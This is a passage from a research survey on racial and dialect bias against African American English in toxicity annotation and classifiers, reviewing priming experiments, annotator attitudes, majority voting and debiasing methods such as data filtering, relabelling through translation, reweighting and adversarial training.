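The researchers took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, sampled to cover different dialects and toxicity labels. They recruited three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected five annotations per tweet from each group. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. The 143 workers in the dialect-priming group also saw which dialect the estimator had assigned to it. For AAE tweets, the 81 workers in the race-priming group were told that the author was probably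 Black or African American. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white.

Every annotator said whether each tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the answers for AAE tweets.

| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect priming | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
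| Offensive to anyone | Race priming | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% |
| Offensive to you | Dialect priming | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| Offensive to you | Race priming | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |

To test the differences, Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 in the control group to 0.44 with either kind of priming, and both reductions were significant. For "offensive to you", only race priming lowered the average significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25.

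Priming therefore helped, but most of the "yes" answers remained. The wording of the question mattered more. In the control group, "yes" was 15.6 percentage points more common for "offensive to anyone" than for "offensive to you", while race priming lowered the "anyone" figure by 12.4 points. A dataset's creators can change how much AAE annotators label toxic just by rewording the question.

It is also unclear whether the primed answers were more accurate, because the researchers had no labels from AAE speakers to compare them with. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had labelled toxic, so some of the "yes" answers that disappeared may have been right. Each condition's 6,755 annotations came from no more than 143 people, so the significance tests overstated the certainty of the results if they treated each person's answers as independent.

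### Did priming correct a misreading?

Sap and colleagues attribute the bias to annotators' insensitivity to differences in dialect. On this account, workers in the control group mistook AAE expressions for insults, and priming corrected the mistake. But both primed groups also read in their instructions that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race-priming instructions included worked examples too, such as a Black user's complaint about "this n\*gga" who kept calling during a shift, marked "not toxic". Some workers may have learned from these instructions, while others may just have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

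Workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who still found a tweet offensive might hesitate to say so after reading that its author was probably Black. The results for "offensive to you" could reflect this. Both primed groups had learned that the words were harmless, but only the group that saw the author's likely race changed its answers significantly.

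But that evidence is weak. Dialect priming also lowered the share of "yes" answers, from 26.9% to 23.2%, and the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two kinds of priming. An author's race is also relevant to the meaning of a reclaimed slur, so a well-informed annotator who wasn't worried about appearances might still change an answer because of it.

Other experiments could separate the explanations. If researchers attributed tweets in standard English to Black authors and the "yes" answers fell for those tweets too, knowledge of AAE could not be the reason. They could also prime AAE speakers, who already know what the words mean, or give annotators who don't speak it a glossary that doesn't mention race.

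Priming could even backfire, because information about a speaker's background can trigger annotators' prejudices as well as help them understand a harmless comment, as Garg and colleagues point out. The average effect in the priming experiment was helpful, but some workers may have become harsher. Developers can give language models similar hints, but Chance and Chang found that definitions in a prompt shifted a model's decisions without improving its reading of the text.

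### Annotators' beliefs

If annotators' attitudes affect their labels, explaining the dialect will correct only some of the errors. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether they do in two surveys of Americans. In one, 641 participants rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, five of which were in AAE and contained no slurs or anti-Black content. In the other, 173 participants rated 571 posts, including 270 AAE posts from the Founta dataset that could contain profanity or reclaimed slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

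Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established scale that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

The paper's results only weakly support the claim in its abstract, repeated in a review by Sabadin and colleagues, that participants who scored high on this scale were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. In the first survey, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.089 with rating AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and did not correlate significantly with rating them as offensive. In the second survey, neither link was significant, though the one with offensiveness came close. For comparison, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings for anti-Black posts was −0.574.

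Political views were more clearly associated with the ratings of AAE. In the second survey, conservatives rated AAE posts as significantly more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The coefficient for racism ratings was 0.206 across all AAE posts and 0.465 for those containing "n\*gga". Sap and colleagues suggest that some people rate AAE posts as racist because they associate the dialect with being Black and regard any reference to race as racist.

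They had also expected higher ratings from people who believe there is one correct way to use English, but found no significant link between that belief and ratings of AAE. Dislike of swearing may matter more. In posts that contained swear words but no AAE, offensiveness ratings correlated with traditional values (0.252) and conservatism (0.171). Swear words account for many of the flags on AAE tweets, so annotators who dislike swearing could label more AAE posts toxic without having any opinion of the dialect.

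### Annotators' race

Black and white participants in the first survey did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This is evidence against a simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which Black annotators understand AAE and white annotators do not. But only about 83 of the 641 participants (13%) were Black. The measured difference was 0.14 standard deviations, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.4, so a moderate difference remains possible. The comparison was also by race rather than by knowledge of AAE, and the five posts contained none of the reclaimed slurs that outsiders find hardest to judge.

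Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They had a company recruit three pools of American raters: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, not a significant difference. African American raters were slightly more likely to see attacks on identity and slightly less likely to see insults.

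These averages hide some large disagreements. On 12.4% of the comments, the average ratings of the control and African American pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, with neither pool consistently harsher. For example, all five control raters but none of the five African American raters marked as toxic a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. Two groups of five from the same pool would also disagree this much on some comments, so only part of the 12.4% can be due to the raters' identity.

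The study is limited as evidence on dialect because Goyal and colleagues chose comments that mention Black people rather than comments in AAE. They also accepted only raters who scored at least 75% on a screening test of toxicity judgments. The test left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it may still have excluded some people whose sense of toxicity differed most from the researchers' own.

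*ModelCitizens* (2025), which also concerns posts about groups, reports that non-Black annotators rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, by contrast, Black participants found anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). An annotator's race therefore seems a poor substitute for direct evidence of whether they understand AAE.

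### Activists as annotators

Another approach is to recruit experts. Zeerak Waseem asked feminist and anti-racism activists to label tweets for a dataset published in 2016. According to Goyal and colleagues, Waseem found that amateurs were more likely than the activists to wrongly label tweets as racist or sexist.

Yet when Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on the activists' labels, it still flagged AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. They conclude that activists may be prone to biases similar to those of academics and crowd-workers.

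The result shows that activists' labels did not remove the gap, but it is weak evidence that the activists misread AAE. They labelled tweets that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had collected using 17 search terms, and the choice of tweets could produce a gap even if every label were correct. The word "b\*tch" is also more than three times as common in the AAE tweets, and the gap is much smaller among tweets that contain it. Waseem chose the activists for their knowledge of racism and sexism, which does not guarantee that they knew AAE usages such as "his ass" to mean "him".

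### Recent work with Black and AAE-speaking annotators

Several recent studies have used annotators from the community, though mostly for tasks other than labelling toxicity. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* compares how people inside and outside the AAE-speaking community label the emotions in tweets. Agreement was low overall, with a kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Insiders generally agreed with one another more than outsiders did, although the differences were small. Insiders also saw more emotion in the tweets, except for disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many AAE features. Outsiders who see disgust where speakers don't might also see hostility, but the annotators did not label toxicity.

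In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators judged whether AAE text would be offensive if it came from a chatbot. They generally disagreed that tweets written by people would be offensive, but were close to neutral about tweets that one model had continued. This is a demanding test for the human tweets, because a chatbot is not a member of the community that speaks AAE. The result suggests that Black readers find a lot of ordinary AAE inoffensive, but the study did not compare them with readers from outside that community.

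The question closest to moderation comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), in which annotators checked translations between AAE and SAE. They labeled each AAE tweet as having no potentially toxic wording, potentially toxic wording with a non-toxic meaning, or toxic wording with a toxic or hostile meaning. Most moderation datasets record only an overall judgment, so they cannot show whether an annotator misunderstood a tweet or understood it and objected to the vocabulary.

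None of these studies compares the toxicity labels that AAE speakers and non-speakers give the same harmless AAE posts. That comparison would most directly measure how often unfamiliarity with the dialect causes a wrong label.

Replacing crowd-workers with language models would not avoid the problem. According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated AAE texts as more toxic than their SAE counterparts.

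### How majority voting adds to the error

Dataset creators usually combine several people's labels by majority vote, which works well when mistakes are rare and independent. When most annotators make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake more common in the final labels than in the individual ones.

As an invented example, suppose that annotators from outside the community misread a harmless AAE post as toxic 60% of the time and AAE speakers do so 10% of the time. Five people label the post independently, and three or more "toxic" votes give it a toxic label. For five outsiders, the probability of a wrong label is:

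P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five of the outsiders misread the post. The same method gives the results for mixed panels.

| AAE speakers on the panel | Outsiders on the panel | Probability of a wrong "toxic" label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.03 |
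| 5 | 0 | 0.01 |

The panel of five outsiders is wrong more often than a single outsider, and a larger panel does worse. A panel of 15 would mislabel the post 79% of the time. If outsiders misread the post only 40% of the time, voting would help, because a panel of five would then be wrong 32% of the time and a panel of 15 would be wrong 21% of the time. Whether voting helps therefore depends heavily on whether more than half of annotators would misread a given post, which will vary from post to post.

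Having one AAE speaker on a panel of five reduces the probability of a wrong label only to 0.51, because the other four can outvote that person. Random recruitment rarely produces a panel with a majority of speakers. If 10% of available workers spoke AAE, about 59% of panels of five would include no speakers, and fewer than 1% would include three or more.

Majority voting also discards the evidence that anyone disagreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, points out that evaluation against the majority label counts a model as wrong when it agrees with the minority of annotators. It recommends publishing every annotator's label. For AAE, this would let researchers find posts where speakers and outsiders disagreed, provided the dataset also records which annotators speak AAE.

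### Models that keep individual labels

The simplest alternative to voting is to train on the share of annotators who called a post toxic. If three out of five did so, the target is 0.6 instead of 1. With y as that share and q as the model's predicted probability, a common loss is:

loss = −[y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when q equals y, so training pushes the model's prediction towards 0.6. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on such shares. The score then reflects how divided the annotators were, but the method still gives every annotator equal weight. In the invented example, a harmless post would get an average target of 0.6 from five outsiders, or 0.5 from four outsiders and one speaker. A model that reproduced those targets would score the post above a threshold of 0.5 in the first case and exactly at it in the second.

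Another option is to predict each annotator's label. In one such design, a shared part of the model processes the post, and a separate output for each annotator learns only from the posts that person labelled. An operator can then average the outputs, measure how much they differ, or give more weight to the outputs for annotators who speak AAE. This requires enough labels from each person, but many crowd-workers label only a few posts.

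Training a model for each group of annotators needs less data from each annotator. Goyal and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on the African American pool's ratings and another on the control pool's. The models scored some comments quite differently. A sarcastic comment mocking the idea that all Black people are the same scored 0.25 on the first model and 0.56 on the second, so only the second would flag it at a threshold of 0.5.

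The researchers compared the models using AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The model trained on African American raters' labels was slightly better on news comments, at 0.914 against 0.903, and worse on HateCheck, at 0.709 against 0.746. But other people wrote or chose the labels in these tests, so a model that perfectly reproduced the African American raters' judgments would lose points wherever those judgments differed from the tests' labels.

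If all five annotators were unfamiliar with AAE, none of these methods can recover how an AAE speaker would read the post, because the individual labels don't contain that information.

### Whose judgment should count

Goyal and colleagues argue that the people most affected by toxicity should have more say in defining it. They note that the annotators of the standard test sets now effectively decide which models count as the best. They would prefer test sets labelled by particular communities, so that a developer could report how well a model works and according to whom. Sabadin and colleagues similarly use native speakers to set the standard for moderation in different languages. They say a system falls short if it is reliably worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful from harmless messages.

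An objection is that members of the same community often disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on moderation of reclaimed language, argues that dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders still ignores the differences among insiders. It criticises an earlier study, which compared white with non-white annotators, for treating all people of colour as if they experienced hate in the same way. Goyal and colleagues also concede that members of a marginalised group can be biased against their own community, and that it is unclear what to do when two groups disagree. A panel of only AAE speakers might therefore still disagree about "n\*gga", and a majority vote would hide that disagreement too.

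The objection is weak when an outsider has simply misunderstood what was said, because a speaker's answer should override that misreading. Whether a forum should allow a reclaimed slur between strangers, however, is a question about rules. Speakers' views also matter here, but knowing the dialect doesn't settle the question, and the forum's other users have a legitimate interest in it.

Sap and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, urge developers to consult everyone whom a moderation system might affect, and mention juries of users as an alternative to leaving the decision to platforms. They also recommend that dataset creators report their annotators' attitudes and demographics. Developers would then know whose judgments a model has learned, but would still have to choose a standard for what counts as offensive. Under a rule against anything that could offend anyone, annotators could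 still label a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur as toxic, even if they understood it perfectly.

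## Correcting the training data

Paying AAE speakers to relabel an old dataset would directly address annotators' mistakes, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper fixes before training, such as removing some examples, giving others more weight or changing labels automatically. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several of these in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. Their experiments, like most of those below, date from 2020 and 2021, so the figures come from an older generation of classifiers.

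Zhou and colleagues used about 86,000 tweets from the later version of the Founta dataset. They left out spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one label, "toxic". They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on each repaired version of the data. They counted a tweet as AAE if the dialect estimator gave AAE the highest probability of any dialect, a much looser rule than the usual cut-off of 0.8.

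### Removing examples

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a surface feature, such as a swear word, that predicts the label but isn't what makes a post toxic. Zhou and colleagues tested two filters, AFLite and DataMaps, designed to remove shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first. Both rest on the assumption that the tweets easiest for a model to classify are the most likely to lead it to learn a shortcut.

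AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and tests each one on tweets it was not trained on. If most of the classifiers label a tweet correctly, AFLite discards it. It repeats this until the dataset has shrunk to the chosen size.

DataMaps instead follows one classifier through training. After each of E passes over the data, it records p, the probability that the classifier gives to the tweet's label, and calculates:

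confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = the standard deviation of p₁, p₂, …, p_E

A tweet is easy if its label gets a probability of about 0.95 on every pass, hard if the probability stays near 0.1, and ambiguous if it swings between 0.2 and 0.9. A developer can then train a new classifier on only the hard or the ambiguous tweets.

Zhou and colleagues used each filter to select a third of the training data, keeping the overall share of toxic tweets the same, and also drew a random third for comparison. The table includes two methods explained later, LMixin and relabelling. F1, scored here out of 100, combines the share of flagged tweets that annotators had labelled toxic with the share of toxic tweets that the classifier flagged. The last two columns come from a separate set of 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race.

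| Training data | Correlation between AAE and "toxic" | F1 | AAE false positive rate | African American users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Original, with LMixin | 0.41 | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 0.40 | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 92.5 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
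| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Filtering barely changed accuracy. The classifiers trained on a third of the data labeled between 93.9% and 94.5% of test tweets correctly, compared with 94.2% for the one trained on everything. Keeping only the hard tweets reduced the AAE false positive rate by about three percentage points. AFLite weakened the link between dialect and toxicity in the data but did not change the false positive rate.

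Training on the hard tweets probably helps because they include harmless AAE that a classifier relying on shortcuts gets wrong. It probably also helps that filtering removes many AAE tweets that contain a slur and are labeled toxic, since these are easy to classify. But filtering cannot correct labels, so it either removes a tweet that annotators misread or keeps it with the wrong label.

The results by race are less encouraging. The original classifier flagged African American users' tweets 1.74 times as often as white users' tweets. The ratio was 1.84 for the classifier trained on hard tweets and 1.60 for the one trained on a random third of the data. Since discarding data at random changed the ratio that much, small improvements in it are poor evidence that a method works. The sample is also small: if it resembled the survey it came from, only about 1,100 of the tweets were by African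 American users, so one percentage point in their flag rate is about 11 tweets.

Developers can also remove tweets to balance the dialects. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, discarded White-aligned tweets from the Founta data until both dialects had the same number of tweets. In a second version, they also gave both dialects the same proportion of each label, so a tweet's dialect alone no longer predicted its label.

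Balancing the label proportions did not close the gap. The false positive rate for "abusive" rose from 8.9% to 10.7% for AAE and from 4.5% to 4.9% for White-aligned English, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. One likely reason is that particular words remain linked to the labels after balancing, and some of those words are more common in AAE. Balancing may still be a useful first step, because adversarial training, covered in the next section, reduced some of the disparities only after the labels were balanced.

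### Training against a known shortcut

LMixin, short for "learned mixin", requires the developer to name the shortcut in advance. A small "bias-only" model predicts toxicity from the shortcut alone, which for dialect means the estimator's probabilities. During training, LMixin combines its prediction, b, with the full classifier's prediction, p:

combined prediction = softmax[log p + g(x) × log b]

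Softmax rescales the results so that the probabilities of "toxic" and "harmless" add up to 1. The function g(x), which the model also learns, sets the bias-only model's weight for tweet x. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

Suppose the full classifier gives an AAE tweet a 0.5 probability of being toxic, the bias-only model gives it 0.8, and g is 1. The combined prediction is then 0.8. If the label is "toxic", the loss is only 0.22, compared with 0.69 for the full classifier alone, so training changes the classifier less. If the label is "harmless", the loss is 1.61, and the classifier has to use something other than dialect to identify the tweet as harmless.

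This worked fairly well for swearing. The original classifier flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets that contained swear words, and a version of LMixin aimed at those words reduced this to 43.7%, although accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. When Zhou and colleagues added the bias-only model back, accuracy recovered almost completely. The original classifier had been using swear words as a shortcut, which raised its accuracy on the test labels.

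For dialect, the false positive rate fell by less than one percentage point. It fell more on the Davidson dataset, from 24.8% to 22.9%, but those figures are consistent with a change of only two tweets out of 105.

Part of the explanation may be that dialect is a weaker shortcut than swearing. The presence of a swear word correlated with the toxic label at 0.67, while the AAE score correlated at 0.41. A bias-only model that predicts labels poorly does little to improve the combined model. Zhou and colleagues dropped two other versions of LMixin, aimed at words for minority groups, because their bias-only models were only 63% and 67% accurate, when calling every tweet harmless would have been about 63% accurate.

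The labels are probably a larger problem. LMixin comes from tasks such as textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another and there is usually one correct answer. If annotators have labelled harmless AAE as toxic, a method that treats their labels as correct can only weaken the link the model learns between AAE and toxicity. Garg and colleagues also report that debiasing methods taken from such tasks have been less effective than expected for toxicity, and they connect this to how subjective toxicity judgments are.

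Errors on reclaimed slurs were especially hard to correct. The test set contained 553 tweets with slurs or other potentially offensive words for minority groups, and judging by the published figures, annotators had labelled only 14 of them harmless. The original classifier flagged 12 of the 14, as did most of the debiased ones. With so few harmless examples, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

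### Correcting labels through translation

Zhou and colleagues then tried changing the labels. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into White-aligned English should have the same label, so a toxic label on the original is suspect if the translation seems harmless.

They used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to translate the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic in the training data. Each prompt contained four example translations from a 1998 essay by the linguist Arthur Spears, followed by the tweet. One example turned "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday".

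Two classifiers then judged each translation, one trained on the original dataset and the other on a version with translated tweets. If either judged the translation harmless, Zhou and colleagues changed the original AAE tweet's label from toxic to harmless. Finally, they trained a new RoBERTa classifier on the original tweets with the corrected labels.

For instance, annotators had labelled as toxic a tweet that complained about slow texters and included the words "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass". GPT-3 rendered this as "don't be mad if I forget about you". The translation was judged non-toxic, so the original tweet was relabelled as non-toxic. This gave the new classifier at least one training example in which "yo ass" simply means "you".

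The procedure changed 954 labels, about 12% of those it considered. The AAE false positive rate fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, the lowest in the comparison, and F1 fell by less than one point. The flag rate for African American users fell to 1.53 times the rate for white users, also the lowest ratio in the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that debiasing methods are much less effective than relabelling. Relabelling beat training on the hard tweets by only one percentage point on false positives, and beat the random third by 0.07 on the ratio between users. They also did not change 954 toxic AAE labels at random as a comparison. Any such change weakens the association between AAE and toxicity in the training data, so some of the improvement might have occurred even if the translations had been useless.

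However, the test may understate the benefit of correcting labels. Zhou and colleagues corrected only the training labels, so harmless AAE tweets that annotators had misread still counted as toxic in the test set. Classifying such a tweet as harmless lowered a classifier's F1 score without improving its false positive rate.

### Problems with the translations

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 of the new labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues do not report a similar check of the 7,306 labels that the procedure left unchanged, so the number of mistakes it missed is unknown.

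Many of these tweets may not have been in AAE. With a cut-off of 0.6, Halevy and colleagues found only 1,265 AAE tweets in the Founta dataset, toxic or not, while Zhou and colleagues used a looser rule and found 8,260 among the toxic tweets alone. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples, which contains some swearing followed by "take a day off man", has no obvious AAE feature.

Zhou and colleagues warn that GPT-3 had probably been trained on few varieties of AAE and that language models sometimes produce toxic text. Mistranslation can cause errors in both directions. A harmless tweet keeps its toxic label if the model adds an insult, and an abusive tweet becomes a harmless example if the model softens one, which teaches the classifier to let similar abuse through. The procedure never changes a label from harmless to toxic, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how much abuse in AAE the new classifier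 missed.

The researchers' choice of examples also determined how GPT-3 translated the reclaimed slur. They acknowledge in a footnote that replacing a word for a minority group can change a sentence's meaning. Yet one of the four examples in the prompt turned "Wassup, n\*gga?" into "What's up bro?", and GPT-3 replaced the word with "guy" in a tweet about a man who "needs anger management" before either classifier processed the tweet. "Guy" may well be the right reading here, but it would be wrong for a tweet in which an outsider uses the word as an insult.

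Using a translation to decide the label also makes White-aligned English the measure of what an AAE tweet means. A poor translation of "They BEEN married", for example, might suggest that the marriage is over. When a meaning has no close equivalent, the classifiers score only what remains after translation. Zhou and colleagues decline to call any dialect "standard" to avoid privileging it, but their procedure still treats White-aligned English as the standard. They present the procedure as a demonstration that labels matter, caution strongly against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead.

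### Giving counterexamples more weight

A developer can also keep every tweet and every label but make some tweets count for more. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, adapted a method from fact-checking software that gives more weight to tweets that go against a pattern in the data. For each two-word phrase j and label c, they calculate:

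b(j,c) = [sum of (1 + αᵢ) over tweets with phrase j and label c] / [sum of (1 + αᵢ) over all tweets with phrase j]

Here αᵢ is the extra weight given to tweet i. Before training, a program searches for the weights that minimise:

[sum over all phrases of the largest b(j,c)] + λ × ‖α‖

The first part is small when no phrase belongs mainly to one label. The second part discourages large weights, and λ controls how strongly. The classifier then trains on a weighted loss, in which qᵢ is the probability it gives to the label of tweet i:

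loss = −sum of (1 + αᵢ) × ln(qᵢ)

Suppose a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one harmless one. With equal weights, its b for "offensive" is 0.9. Setting α to 8 for the harmless tweet makes it count nine times, and b falls to 0.5. But if the phrase never appears in a harmless tweet, b stays at 1 whatever the weights. The method therefore needs harmless AAE examples, which the Davidson dataset mostly lacks, and it makes the classifier depend heavily on the few that exist.

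Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on the Davidson dataset and on a combination of the two Waseem datasets. They then ran the classifiers on 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets, none of which had toxicity labels. The table gives the average probability of each class and the published ratios.

| Dataset and class | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio | AAE, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio |
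|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Davidson, offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, but for sexism the gap between the dialects widened from 10.7 to 14.3 percentage points. The average probability for AAE tweets rose by more than seven points, and the ratio fell only because the probability for white-aligned tweets rose proportionally more. The results for the Davidson dataset are better, since the probabilities for AAE tweets fell in both classes.

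With weighting, F1 fell from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop to test sets that contain the same associations between phrases and labels as the training data. That is plausible, but the weighted classifiers may also have missed more real abuse, and the unlabelled tweets cannot be used to check this.

Before correction, Mozafari and colleagues' BERT classifier flagged AAE tweets as racist more often than white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues' simpler classifier, trained on the larger of the two Waseem datasets, had flagged white-aligned tweets as racist about twice as often as AAE tweets. Mozafari and colleagues found that most of the AAE tweets their classifier labelled racist contained "n\*gga" or "b\*tch", and they suspect that BERT had already linked such words to race in pretraining. If so, correcting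 the labelled tweets can remove only part of the bias.

### Adding dialect text

Adding AAE posts, a form of data augmentation, could supply the harmless examples that filtering and weighting need. A program such as VALUE can rewrite an SAE post in AAE and give the new version the same label.

Balancing the data takes fewer rewritten posts if they are all harmless. In Halevy and colleagues' combined data, adding about 10,000 harmless AAE posts would lower the toxic share of AAE from 94% to 36%, the SAE level. Rewriting 10,000 SAE posts of which 36% were toxic would lower it only to about 58%, and even 50,000 would leave it at about 42%. But if all the synthetic posts were harmless, the classifier could learn to treat the rewriting program's quirks as a sign of safe text while still penalising AAE written by people. Rewriting some toxic posts as well would reduce this risk.

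Neither VALUE nor Multi-VALUE reliably produces friendly uses of "n\*gga" or "his ass", so their synthetic posts would also lack much of the vocabulary that raises toxicity scores.

Language models write more freely but don't necessarily write better AAE. Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by AAE speakers, looking at features such as "ain't", and found that the models usually underused and misused the dialect. A classifier trained on such text might learn to accept a caricature of AAE. Keeping only the synthetic posts that score highest on an automatic quality check could make this worse by discarding the most distinctive AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score text to help train chatbots on human preferences. The reward models frequently scored White-aligned text above AAE, and their agreement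 with human preferences was about 4% lower on AAE.

### Newer models and community annotators

Current language models can label posts directly, which is simpler than translating them first. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to relabel seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the new labels. Those classifiers still put AAE tweets in classes such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than SAE tweets, and had a higher false positive rate on AAE. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the difference larger, whereas mentioning it to human annotators had made them more lenient. Replacing the crowd-workers' labels with the models' labels did not remove the gap, though the result doesn't show which labels are better.

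*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that language models changed their hate-speech verdicts more often when a text contained features of a dialect than when it stated the speaker's identity outright. Larger models were more consistent, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

A more careful update of Zhou and colleagues' method would have a current model translate each tweet and have AAE speakers check the translation. Translation is still a weak point. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* tested six language models on tasks that included converting text between AAE and standard English, and found performance gaps between the two varieties. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

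Asking a model to answer as an AAE speaker is a doubtful substitute for hiring one, although it would be cheaper. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, compared human annotators with language models told to adopt a persona, and found that the models' biases differed significantly from the people's.

Community annotators can also correct mistakes that Zhou and colleagues' procedure cannot, because it only removes toxic labels. *ModelCitizens* distinguishes "amplified harm", where outsiders object to something that members of the targeted group consider benign, from "missed harm", where outsiders overlook something that members find harmful. Removing toxic labels addresses only amplified harm.

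So far, researchers have used labels from AAE speakers mostly to test models. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* collected labels for 875 tweets, using only African American annotators fluent in AAE for the tweets with many dialect features. Judged against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of AAE tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in general American English. The same approach could also produce labels for training toxicity classifiers.

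The work looks manageable. Having five AAE speakers label each of the 8,260 tweets that Zhou and colleagues sent to GPT-3 would take about 41,000 judgments. Goyal and colleagues collected roughly three times as many from their African American raters alone, although they did not select those raters for their knowledge of AAE.

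## Changing how the classifier is trained or applied

A developer can leave the training data alone and instead change the training objective, the model's structure or the rule that turns scores into flags. Some researchers who have tried this aim to stop the classifier from using dialect, while others give it information about the dialect so that it can interpret a post correctly.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

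*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses adversarial training, which trains two parts of a model against each other. An encoder turns a post into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict the toxicity label, and an adversary uses them to predict whether the post is in AAE. If the adversary does no better than chance, the numbers contain little information about dialect that could bias the toxicity prediction.

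In the first phase, Xia and colleagues trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. For each post x with toxicity label y, they minimised the loss:

L(C(H(x)), y)

At this point the encoder still captures dialect, because dialect helps to predict the labels. The second phase alternates between two steps, where z is the dialect label that the estimator gave the post:

Adversary: minimise L(D(H(x)), z)

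Encoder and classifier: minimise α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

The last term of the loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the adversary gives a post a 50% chance of being in AAE. At 90%, it is 1.20. Training therefore changes the encoder so that the adversary is less able to distinguish posts by dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding dialect. Larger values led to overfitting, and values near zero severely reduced accuracy.

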